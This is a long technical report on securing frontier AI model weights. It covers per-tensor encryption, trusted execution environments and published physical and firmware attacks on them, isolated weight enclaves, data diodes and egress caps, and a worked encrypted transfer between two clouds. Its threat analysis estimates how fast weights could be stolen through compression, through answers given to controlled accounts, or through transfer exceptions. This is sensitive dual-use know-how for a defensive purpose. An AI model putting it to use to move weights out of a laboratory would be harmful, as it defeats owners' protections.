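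A model's weights consist of many arrays, called tensors. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own random data key, then encrypts all the data keys with a single master key. The file's header stays readable, so existing software can still find each tensor. The developer signs the header, which also holds the encrypted data keys, the addresses for fetching the master key and signing key, and the access policies.

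To load the model, a program checks the header's signature and then a local policy, which might require a particular device. It sends the header and its measurements to a remote key service. The service checks the signature again and applies a second policy, which might, for example, require the machine to have an approved TEE. If the machine passes, the service returns the master key. The program then decrypts each tensor when it first needs it and keeps the result in memory.

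Only the remote policy restrains a dishonest recipient, because the local policy runs on the recipient's machine, where the recipient could replace the loading program with one that doesn't enforce it. As with other signed models, the recipient must know in advance whose signing key to expect, rather than trust the address in the header.

Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors to stop someone who has the file but not the keys. They assume the key service is trustworthy and do not address how to protect it. If an authorised customer loads the model on an ordinary computer, one of its employees could save the master key or copy the decrypted tensors from memory. CryptoTensors would therefore have prevented Mistral's leak only if the remote policy had required a TEE.

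### The cost of loading an encrypted model

The researchers tested six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on a server with 512 GB of memory and a hard disk. They compared ordinary safetensors files with files fully encrypted using 256-bit AES, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives results for the largest model. Transformers and vLLM are programs for running language models.

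| Measurement, 32-billion-parameter model | Safetensors | CryptoTensors, encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the file from PyTorch | 77 s | 150 s |
| Loading in Transformers | 21 s | 108 s |
| Loading in vLLM | 7.6 s | 112 s |
| Output speed in vLLM, word fragments per second | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Peak memory when reading every tensor in PyTorch | 60 GiB | 181 GiB |

Encryption slowed loading considerably but barely affected the model afterwards. It added only 178 kilobytes to the file. Zhu and colleagues report that loading in vLLM was about eight times slower on average, but their timings show slowdowns of 6 to 20 times, with an average of 13.

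The baseline load time of 7.6 seconds is probably too short to represent a first load from disk. A hard disk would need around four minutes to read this model's 65 gigabytes, which suggests that the files were already in memory from an earlier run. On a first load, reading from the disk would take most of the time for both formats, so encryption would increase the load time by a much smaller percentage.

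At the measured rate, a single machine would take about an hour to load a two-terabyte model. Most of that delay is avoidable. When the researchers timed one 300-megabyte tensor, decryption took only 14% of the total, and copying data between parts of the program took nearly all the rest. Decrypting two terabytes would take about six minutes on its own.

### Encrypting tensors or whole files

A laboratory could instead encrypt the entire file and decrypt all of it before use. Zhu and colleagues argue against this but did not measure how long it takes. Their main objection is that programs can no longer read the header and load only the tensors they need, which matters when a large model is spread over many machines and each needs only its own share. Whole-file decryption may also require space for a second complete copy, which the recipient must keep inside the protected environment.

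Separate keys for each tensor also avoid a limit of AES-GCM, the version of AES that CryptoTensors uses. AES-GCM can encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so even without separate keys, a two-terabyte file must be split into at least 30 pieces. A laboratory could encrypt these pieces separately and let each machine fetch only the ones it needs, which would keep some of the benefit of selective loading.

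Encrypting the whole file hides more than CryptoTensors does, because CryptoTensors leaves the header readable. The header reveals the name, shape and number type of every tensor, and therefore much of the model's architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want to keep secret. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes keeping a whole container, a package that holds the model and the software around it, encrypted until it reaches a verified TEE. A laboratory can use both methods by sending CryptoTensors files inside an encrypted package and removing only the outer layer of encryption on arrival.

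CryptoTensors also lets a developer encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of one model's tensors added about 5% to the time needed to save it. Partial encryption may suit a company that has modified a few layers of a public model. Encrypting only 10% of a secret frontier model's tensors would protect it poorly, because a thief would get the other 90% and might be able to retrain the missing ones.

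### What companies sell and what they propose

Hardware for confidential computing is commercially available, and AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer some form of it as a service. There is much less evidence that AI laboratories use it to keep their own weights from the people running the machines.

| System | Status | Does it protect weights from the machine's operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Product for customers' own data centres | Yes, according to the vendors |
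| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Product announced in September 2026 | Its stated purpose is to protect customers' data |
| Google's Confidential G4 machines | Preview | They can, if the developer sets up key release |
| NVIDIA's on-premises architecture | Published blueprint | Yes, by design |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | Yes, by design |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Published principles | Yes, by design |
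| CryptoTensors | Research prototype | Only when combined with a TEE |

Gemini is the closest to a shipped example of this approach. Google Cloud offers the models on NVIDIA Blackwell systems in customers' data centres, and IT-Online reports that confidential computing protects both the models and the customers' prompts there. Neither Google Cloud nor IT-Online describes how Google releases the decryption keys or who has tested the protection.

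Cohere's Model Vault is meant to protect customers' data rather than model weights. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that it hides this data from both Cohere and the cloud company. The same hardware could protect the weights, but only if the laboratory also controlled the release of the decryption key.

The Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, is a proposed standard for releasing decryption keys to approved machines. The developer signs the conditions under which a machine may have the key, and can later withdraw access. A key broker enforces the conditions and sends each machine a fresh random challenge, so an attacker cannot reuse old evidence. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE reports running this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel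 servers. However, the public demonstration uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks.

Confidential computing has been adopted slowly, partly because it slows models down. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that most models still run without it, and they cite delays of roughly 10–20%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports smaller losses on newer hardware, between 1.0% and 7.5% of output for a 397-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA sells the hardware, but if its figures are typical, speed is now a weak reason to leave valuable weights unprotected.

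Security specialists still treat confidential computing for AI as unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. These leaders ranked confidential computing for weights and other sensitive components fourth in importance. Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, helped design and write the study.

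### Physical attacks since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated TEEs by attaching small devices to a server's memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for under $1,000 and used it to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server. The key let them sign false evidence for software running outside any TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without protection.

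The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) required only $159 of parts and one brief visit to the machine. On Intel's system, the researchers made their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. A key service that accepted the virtual machine's evidence would have sent it the key to the weights. The researchers say an attacker might get access through, for example, a rogue technician, tampering during delivery or a government order.

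Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The companies had taken the same position on TEE.fail, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. A software update could not easily fix the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack to the way current processors encrypt memory, and concludes that the remedy is new hardware.

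The chip makers' reply is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where an outsider would have to get past the guards and into the right rack. It does little to reassure a laboratory that delivers a model to a customer's premises, because the customer controls the building. A TEE would probably have stopped an employee like the one who leaked Mistral's model from simply copying a file, but it might not stop a company or government determined to take the weights from a machine it owned.

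### Dependence on a few chip makers' keys

Attestation also has a single point of failure, like Microsoft's signing key. A key service accepts evidence because its signature traces back to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key.

If the service accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key in private and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights from anywhere, without touching the laboratory's servers. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors in secure locations, which would force an attacker to reach one of those machines. This suits weight transfers well, since a laboratory usually knows exactly which machines should receive a model.

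Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. AMD issued firmware updates, so a key service should refuse machines with older firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract the secret from which chips in one older generation of AMD processors derive their attestation keys. Updating the firmware may not restore trust in a chip after that secret has leaked.

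An attacker could also divert some attested connections to a compromised machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a different one. None of the seven methods the researchers tested for tying the attestation evidence to the connection prevented this. Encrypting the data key to the temporary public key in the evidence should help, because the wrong machine could not decrypt the data key. A laboratory should still have specialists analyse the exact exchange before relying on it.

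### Weights in accelerator memory

While the model runs, its weights sit in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as protected there. Jain and colleagues explain that this protection consists of access controls, which block unauthorised software from reading the memory. The weights are not encrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow.

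Someone who bypassed the controls or probed the memory directly could therefore recover readable weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, lists opening the chip package to probe this memory as an attack outside its scope. It also warns that an attacker who takes over the confidential virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection without probing the memory.

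Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. Their software, CloakLM, needs no new hardware, and they say it makes theft harder but doesn't guarantee secrecy. For most laboratories this is less urgent than securing the key service and choosing which machines may receive the key, because opening a GPU package takes specialised equipment and risks destroying the chip, while an administrator who can edit the key policy may need only a few minutes to obtain the key.

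## Separate channels for weights in security standards and data-centre designs

An intruder who gets past the protections on a GPU still has to get the weights out of the building. Two designs published in 2026 focus on this step. Both keep weights on isolated machines and restrict what can cross the boundary around them, so that a whole model is hard to move out through the channel used for everyday prompts and answers.

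### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary first version of a standard for SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. It consists of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It aims to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

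The draft describes one isolated area inside another. The outer area, called the SL5 Network, can span several sites but has no connection to any outside network. Inside it, Weight Enclaves hold the most capable models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including training systems. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves. Only code that the laboratory has tested and signed can run there.

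A laboratory that trains a model inside an enclave does not need to import the weights. To copy them to a second enclave, it has to carry them on encrypted drives, because the draft caps the rate at which data may leave an enclave and requires physical media for anything above the cap. Data from outside the SL5 Network waits in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. A model from another company would presumably enter the same way.

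Answers and research results may leave an enclave over the capped link. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest first removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending only summaries. They do not require any link to be one-way.

Two people must authorise sensitive operations on weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearances. Each laboratory draws up its own list of these operations. Raising the cap ought to be on that list, though the draft does not include it. The laboratory also sets the cap, since the draft gives no figure and leaves the right threshold open.

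### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers a narrower task, running models that a laboratory has already trained. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. The protocols that carry data between the parts are formally verified, meaning that engineers prove mathematically that they follow their specification. The software is fixed, connectivity is limited and few people may enter.

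In such a facility, weights would need to enter only when the operator installed a new model. Prompts have to enter and answers leave all day, so a design that relied on diodes for this traffic would need at least one in each direction. The outgoing path needs the most scrutiny, because an attacker who controlled the model's server could try to send out weights in place of answers. Because the software is fixed, nobody has to bring in new code every day, which is a common reason for making exceptions.

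RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says they can be built today with proven technology. The SL5 draft targets 2028 or 2029. Scope probably explains part of the difference, since a centre with fixed software has much less to protect than one where researchers keep training and changing models. Thiergart and colleagues also want security features that current AI chips lack.

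### What a data diode protects

A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source for that fibre, so software there cannot send anything back, whoever controls it.

A data diode's direction determines whose secrets it protects. If it points into an enclave, weights can enter, and an attacker inside can't use the diode to get them out. But harmful files can also enter, and the diode doesn't stop weights from leaving the sender's site. If it points out of the enclave, outsiders can't use it to send in commands, but weights can escape through it. In a transfer from a training site to a serving site, the diode therefore protects what is already at the serving site, and the training site needs another way to control what it sends.

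One-way links also complicate file transfer, because the recipient normally confirms what has arrived and the sender resends whatever is missing. A two-terabyte file sent in 1,400-byte packets needs about 1.4 billion packets. If one in a million is lost, the recipient is missing about 1,400 packets and cannot request them again.

An error-correcting code lets the recipient recover lost packets with much less extra data than sending the whole file twice. In a simple version, two packets contain 12 and 7, and a third contains their sum, 19. If one of the first two packets is lost, the recipient can work out its number from the other two. A stronger code might add five packets to every 100 and recover the group from any 100 of the 105. This would add about 80 seconds to a transfer at 10 Gbit/s. But losses often come in bursts. If the receiving machine stalls for one millisecond at that speed,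 it misses about 900 packets in a row, so the sender has to spread each group over a longer period.

The sender still doesn't know whether the file arrived. The recipient can check the signed manifest and confirm by telephone, which is practical for a monthly transfer. An automatic return line would be more convenient, but it would also let data out. Even one bit of acknowledgement per packet adds up to about 180 megabytes, which is too little to hold the model but far more than enough for the 32-byte key that decrypts it.

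### Egress limits and compression

An egress limit keeps the link two-way and caps the data going out. At 1 megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model takes

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. If the attackers compress the weights sixteenfold first, they have only 125 gigabytes to send, and the time falls to about a day and a half.

Brown and colleagues report sixteenfold compression of Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, though the reduction from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. After some retraining, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The score of the larger Qwen2-7B fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, but that model received only a twentieth as much retraining.

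Both models are far smaller than a frontier model, so the result may not apply to one. Brown and colleagues found some evidence that larger models compress more easily, including signs that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. For that model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well it answered questions. A laboratory choosing a limit should still assume at least sixteenfold compression, because a thief can spend much more on retraining than these researchers did.

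Delaying such a thief for a year would require a limit of about 4 kilobytes per second, or roughly 1,000 word fragments of plain text. That may be enough for a research team reading results, but it is far too little for a service with millions of users.

The limit should be physical if possible. An attacker who controls a router can change a limit in its settings, but can't make a slow cable faster. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, makes this point about network cables in general. An old-fashioned serial cable at 115,200 bits per second carries about 11.5 kilobytes of data per second. Sending the full model through it would take five and a half years, and sending a copy compressed sixteenfold would take about four months.

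Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. It did not publish the maximum rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long stealing the weights would take.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public AI service has to send out a lot of data, and attackers could hide pieces of the weights in it. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the server for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and controls 200,000 user accounts. They assume that a tenth of the data sent to those accounts can carry hidden weights. The table applies their formula to what each account receives per day.

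| Daily output per account | Time to steal the full model | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column is close to a worst case. At roughly this level of compression, Qwen2-1.5B scored 48.4% on MMLU, so a thief would lose some of the model's ability. The figures for voice and video are alarming even without compression. A laboratory can put the machines that generate voice and images outside the language model's boundary, so that only text has to cross it.

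A slow theft also gives defenders longer to notice. If they have a 0.1% chance of detecting the attacker each day, the six-month theft succeeds 83% of the time and the 16-year theft only 0.2% of the time.

Text alone can still exceed a tight limit. If 100 million people each receive ten pages a day, the service sends out about 3 terabytes, more than our two-terabyte model. A limit on the whole service would therefore have to be loose, so the laboratory would also need to monitor individual accounts and servers. Thiergart and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty because their main case is a laboratory that uses its models internally to automate research. They acknowledge that a bandwidth cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and call for other controls where it isn't.

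### The exception as a target

A limit that delays a thief for 23 days delays the owner for just as long. A laboratory that needs to deliver a checkpoint the next day therefore has to raise the limit or use a route that bypasses it. An attacker who can trigger or imitate that exception can steal the weights without the delay.

The table compares three ways to make the exception for a two-terabyte transfer. It assumes a 10 Gbit/s network, drives that read and write at 500 megabytes per second, and four hours to transport the drives by road.

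| Route | Time needed | When attackers can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent fast link | 27 minutes | At any time | A compromised machine at the sending end may be enough |
| Link that two people open for an hour each month | 27 minutes, plus the wait for approval | For one hour in about 730 | Attackers may wait, or deceive the approvers |
| Encrypted drives carried by hand | Just over 6 hours | While someone can reach the drives or the drive ports | Staff, couriers and leaked keys |

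The permanent link is the easiest to use but the hardest to defend. It could carry 54 copies of the model in a day. End-to-end encryption would stop someone who tapped the cable from reading the laboratory's own transfer, but an attacker inside the enclave could make another copy and encrypt it with a different key. The two encrypted files would look much the same to anyone inspecting the traffic.

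A scheduled link gives attackers far less time, though one hour is still enough to send two full copies of the weights, or 36 copies compressed sixteenfold. A laboratory can reduce this risk by running a separate transfer network, with a cable that joins only the two transfer hosts and is physically disconnected between transfers. A counter should cut the link after the expected amount of data has passed. If it allowed an extra 5%, or 100 gigabytes, a second copy compressed sixteenfold would not fit, but one compressed a hundredfold, to 20 gigabytes, would.

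The two approvers should each see the file's hash, size and destination on a device that the transfer host doesn't control. Otherwise an attacker on that host could show them the details of the right transfer and send something else. The encryption program should also run on a separate machine, because the approvers can't tell from the encrypted file whose key will open it.

Carrying drives by hand, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, removes the online link. It is slower for one model but scales well, because a courier can easily carry twenty drives. However, drives bypass the egress limit, which can't stop something as small as a key. Someone who copied the encrypted drive on the road would need only an accomplice or a compromised program inside the enclave to send out the key. The laboratory should therefore wrap the data key for the recipient's HSM and delete its own copy before the drive leaves.

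The ports that accept the drives are another risk, because an insider with a portable drive could copy the weights without using the network. The SL5 draft's rule that two cleared people must always be present in the secure area helps guard against this. Drives can also carry malicious files into the enclave, and a returning drive could carry weights out. Destroying each drive after delivery removes the risk from returning drives at little cost.

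A watermark could help trace a leak through any of these routes. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit record of time and place in one layer of a model and could still read it after further training, though they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A laboratory could mark each recipient's copy differently. Since the mark changes the weights, each copy would need its own signed manifest.

For a checkpoint that moves once a month, the scheduled link seems the best choice for most laboratories. It is nearly as fast as the permanent link and doesn't require regular use of drive ports. Drives make more sense for an isolated site that should never have a fast connection.

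### The EU code and the NIST draft

The rules that laboratories face are much less detailed than these designs. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to encrypting unreleased weights with at least 256-bit security when they store or move them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity whether or not they sign the code, and following the code is one way to show compliance.

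The code gives no figure for how fast data may leave. The file-transfer gateway in the opening example would arguably satisfy the code's encryption commitment, even though it could read the weights.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), does not bind private companies. It suggests that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic through their incoming and outgoing gateways, but gives no rate. It also describes a data transfer node, a gateway meant to move large files in and out quickly. A laboratory that adopted both would have to reconcile the rate limit with an exception for large transfers, and the draft gives no procedure for doing so.

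Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers may intercept traffic on the long-distance links between data centres. They recommend human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. A laboratory could reasonably apply that advice to bulk transfers, but their draft does not specify who should approve them or hold the keys.

The public comment period ended on 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary, but some companies may eventually have to follow the final version. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that government purchasing rules have made earlier NIST publications compulsory for some contractors. Customers could also write the final version into their contracts with AI companies.

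The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that older, widely used standards for data centres that train frontier models also do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoints. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system until better rules exist. That would give the transfer host stricter controls than an ordinary file server.

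### Cost and research speed

Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government help build them. Competition discourages a company from paying for this alone, because rivals that spend less on security can move faster. Nevo would start with small data centres that run models but do not train them, the kind of facility RAND also designed.

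*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. The SL5 draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other items that take years to obtain, so that a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Separate cable routes and secure rooms for loading drives are easy to include in a new building's plans, even if the laboratory does not use them at first.

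Laboratories can reach a lower security level much sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, which RAND expects a company to be able to introduce within six to twelve months. A laboratory should not delay this work to build an elaborate transfer network. An egress limit and a transfer host with few other functions cost less and are useful at either level.

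How much research slows down depends on what the laboratory wants to do. Delivering one finished model a month on a drive takes a few hours each time. The enclave's software rules are likely to cause more daily frustration, because researchers can't write code interactively beside the weights and have to wait for testing and signing. Thiergart and colleagues let researchers try out unreviewed code elsewhere in the SL5 Network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

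Training one model across several sites is much harder under the cap. The sites have to exchange updates to the weights, and a full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is another two terabytes. Exchanging a full set every ten seconds would require 1.6 terabits per second. Daily couriers would allow one exchange a day instead of 8,640.

Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges on drives as a speculative option, and accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. They also doubt whether long-distance links can be secured against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in a row. Companies are still building such links. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft connecting distant data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together almost in real time.

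A laboratory that needs this speed must keep a permanent fast link and accept the risk. It should then treat the connected sites as one trust boundary and protect them all to the same standard, because an attacker who takes over the weakest site may be able to collect the whole model there.

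## A worked transfer of a two-terabyte model between two clouds

A laboratory that delivers one finished model a month can set up a route for each transfer and take it down afterwards, so it does not need a permanent fast link between its sites. In the following invented example, a laboratory has trained a two-terabyte model in Cloud A and wants to run it in Cloud B, which belongs to another company. The model consists of 400 files of 5 gigabytes each.

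An encryption host in Cloud A reads the original files and puts encrypted copies in temporary storage called the outbox. A transfer server copies them over a private link to the inbox, which is temporary storage in Cloud B. The destination, a machine in Cloud B, decrypts the files and runs the model. A third company runs the KMS that holds the destination's private key.

Private links of this kind already exist. AWS (2026) describes a link to Google Cloud that the two companies can set up in minutes. The customer requests the link in one cloud and enters an activation key in the other, so a laboratory can assign each step to a different person.

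### From approval to deletion

1. Two people approve a request that names the model version, the destination and the expected size. They give it an identifier, here 0417.
2. The laboratory creates a key pair in the KMS for this transfer only and confirms the public key through a separate channel. It also specifies the one machine that may receive the data key, provided that the machine passes attestation.
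3. The encryption host splits each file into chunks of 64 mebibytes (MiB), about 67 megabytes.
4. It encrypts the chunks under a new data key, wraps that key with the destination's public key and deletes its own copy.
5. A separate machine signs a manifest containing the hash of every encrypted file, the transfer identifier, the model version and the recipient.
6. The encryption host uploads the encrypted files to the outbox. The wrapped key and the manifest travel by a different path.
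7. The transfer server copies the files to the inbox.
8. A machine in Cloud B that has no decryption key checks the files against the manifest.
9. Two people approve the release of the key. The KMS unwraps it and sends it to the destination in encrypted form.
10. The destination decrypts the chunks in memory and loads the model.
11. The laboratory deletes the encrypted copies, the private key and every login it created for the transfer.
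12. Someone who took no part in the transfer reviews the logs, looking for a second unwrapping request or for much more than two terabytes leaving the outbox.

Because the manifest covers the encrypted files, the laboratory can find missing or altered data before anyone in Cloud B can read the weights. If the destination has to reload the model after a restart, it needs its own stored copy, encrypted with a different key.

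Google's *Tink Wire Format*, part of the documentation for its Tink cryptography library, puts the wrapped data key at the front of the encrypted file. This is convenient, but anyone who copies the file also gets the wrapped key. If the two are sent separately, an attacker has to find both.

### Why the model has to be in pieces

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* specifies Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which extends AES to longer messages. GCM encrypts a series of counter values with AES to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then combines that stream with the data.

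GCM can't encrypt the whole model as one message because its 32-bit counter would run out of new values. NIST limits each message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, or just under 64 gibibytes.

Each 5-gigabyte file would fit in one GCM message, but smaller chunks are more practical. GCM adds a check value, called an authentication tag, to each message, and the recipient can't trust any of the message until it has processed all of it. A single damaged bit would mean resending 5 gigabytes if each file were one message, but only 67 megabytes if the files were split into 64 MiB chunks.

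The number of chunks is

2 × 10¹² ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 29,800.

Splitting each file separately gives slightly more chunks, because the last chunk of each file is only about half full. Each file needs 75 chunks, for a total of 30,000.

### Unique nonces and authentication tags

Every message encrypted under the same key needs a different nonce, a number that GCM uses to start its counter. If two messages share a key and a nonce, they also share the stream that hides them. Suppose the stream begins 0011, and GCM combines it with the data by writing 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

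- The first message, 1010, becomes 1001.
- The second message, 1100, becomes 1111.

An attacker who compares 1001 with 1111 in the same way gets 0110, which is also the result of comparing the two original messages. If the attacker already knows the first message, they can then work out the second. A laboratory that reused its keys and nonces for two checkpoints could therefore lose a secret model to someone who had the earlier version.

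The tag detects changes to the encrypted file. Without it, an attacker could flip a bit of a weight by flipping the same bit of the encrypted file. GCM calculates the 16-byte tag from the encrypted data and a secret value derived from the key, so a changed file has a negligible chance of passing the tag check. Repeating a nonce can reveal that secret value and let an attacker forge tags. NIST considers using unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

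Random nonces would be safe for a transfer of this size. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) describes ways to relax the limit of 2³² random nonces per key, a limit that is a problem for very busy systems. This transfer needs about 1/140,000 of that number. Numbered nonces are still better here because they also fix the order of the chunks.

### Fixing each chunk in its place

Encrypting the chunks separately is not enough, because an attacker could then drop or reorder them without detection (Hoang and Shen, 2020, *Security of Streaming Encryption in Google's Tink Library*). Every remaining tag would be valid, but the model's layers might be scrambled.

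Google's format for Tink prevents this. It is loosely based on an earlier published method called STREAM, and the encryption host can apply it to each file as follows:

1. It chooses a random 32-byte value, called a salt, and a random 7-byte prefix.
2. It feeds the data key, the salt and some associated data into a function that produces a key for this file alone. The associated data is text that both sides know, such as "transfer 0417, file 112 of 400" and the file's name.
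3. It numbers the chunks from zero and builds a 12-byte nonce for each one. This consists of the prefix, the chunk number in four bytes, and a last byte that is 1 for the final chunk and 0 for the others.
4. It encrypts each chunk with the file's key and the chunk's nonce, then adds the tag.

The destination rebuilds the keys and nonces from what it expects to receive, so a chunk in the wrong place doesn't decrypt.

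| Attacker's change | Result at the destination |
|---|---|
| Swap chunks 8 and 9 | Both tags fail because the numbers are wrong |
| Remove chunk 8 | Chunk 9 fails in its place |
| Cut off the end of a file | No valid final chunk arrives |
| Swap two whole files | The file keys don't match |
| Replay a file from transfer 0416 | The data key and identifier don't match |
| Remove a whole file | The tags can't reveal this, but the signed manifest lists 400 files |

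The loading program must reject a shortened file. Google warns that a program may confuse a decryption error with the normal end of a file, which would let an attacker cut the file short. The destination should load nothing until it has decrypted a valid final chunk of every file.

Hoang and Shen proved the format secure if GCM and the key-derivation function are secure. They also found that its protection weakens if the random number generator fails in certain ways, and proposed two more robust versions. Google adds that programs using the format may not be safe if they fork (make running copies of themselves), because two copies could then draw the same salt and prefix. A laboratory that encrypts many files in parallel could easily run into this, but including the file name in the associated data gives each file a different key even if the salts match.

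The laboratory can resume an interrupted upload by resending the same encrypted chunks. It must not change a file and encrypt it again with the old salt and prefix. Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* explains that replacing a chunk in place amounts to reusing a nonce. If the encryption host crashes partway through a file, it should encrypt that file again from the beginning with a new salt.

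The tags and file headers add about half a megabyte to the two terabytes. A laboratory does not need to write this code, because Google publishes Tink, and RustCrypto's *aead-stream 0.6.0* is a separate implementation of STREAM. Both ends must use the same format.

### How long the transfer takes

Encryption takes only a few minutes. *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a change to Google's BoringSSL cryptography library, includes speed tests of AES-256-GCM on several processors.

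| Processor | Encryption speed | Time for two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 4 | 10.1 GB/s | 3.3 minutes |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 12.7 GB/s | 2.6 minutes |
| AMD Zen 5 | 26.4 GB/s | 1.3 minutes |

These tests used 16-kibibyte messages, which fit in a processor's fast memory. Larger chunks may be slower, and a poorly designed program can waste far more time than the cipher takes. Zhu and colleagues found this both when loading CryptoTensors files and when saving them. During saving, making an extra copy of a tensor in memory took more than three times as long as encrypting it.

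Encryption need not slow disk writes much either. AMD's *Accelerating Applications with AOCL Cryptography* (2026) reports that encrypted sequential writes to a database stayed within 2% of the unencrypted speed. AMD ran these tests on its own software and used a version of AES without authentication tags, so GCM might be slightly slower.

Chunk size also affects network speed. In tests included with Skyplane, a tool for copying data between clouds, 5 MiB chunks moved between two AWS Regions at 1.36 Gbit/s and 64 MiB chunks at 6.91 Gbit/s. The model would take about 3.3 hours to transfer at the slower speed and 39 minutes at the faster one. A link between two companies may perform differently, but the results support using fairly large chunks.

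The next table uses Skyplane's faster figure for the copy and assumes that storage can read or write 2 gigabytes per second.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Read, encrypt and upload to the outbox | 17 minutes |
| Copy to the inbox | 39 minutes |
| Check the encrypted files against the manifest | 17 minutes |
| Decrypt and load | 17 minutes |
| Total | About an hour and a half |

Copying the files directly and loading them without these protections would take about 56 minutes. The protections add half an hour, almost all of it spent reading and writing the files again. Cloud B could save most of the checking time by hashing files as they arrive. Waiting for the approvers may take longer than any technical step.

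The link itself is cheap. webhosting.today's *AWS connected its network to Google Cloud with no egress fees* (2026) lists a price of $12.33 an hour for 10 Gbit/s, with no charge per gigabyte, so two hours would cost about $25. In May AWS added a free tier at 500 Mbit/s, which would take almost nine hours to transfer this model. That might be acceptable for a monthly delivery, but it gives attackers more time to interfere and means staff must monitor the transfer for longer.

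### What each compromised component allows

The table gives an attacker full control of one component at a time.

| Component | Read the weights? | Alter them? | Block the transfer? | Control that limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer server | No | Changes fail the checks | Yes | Encryption before upload; backup route |
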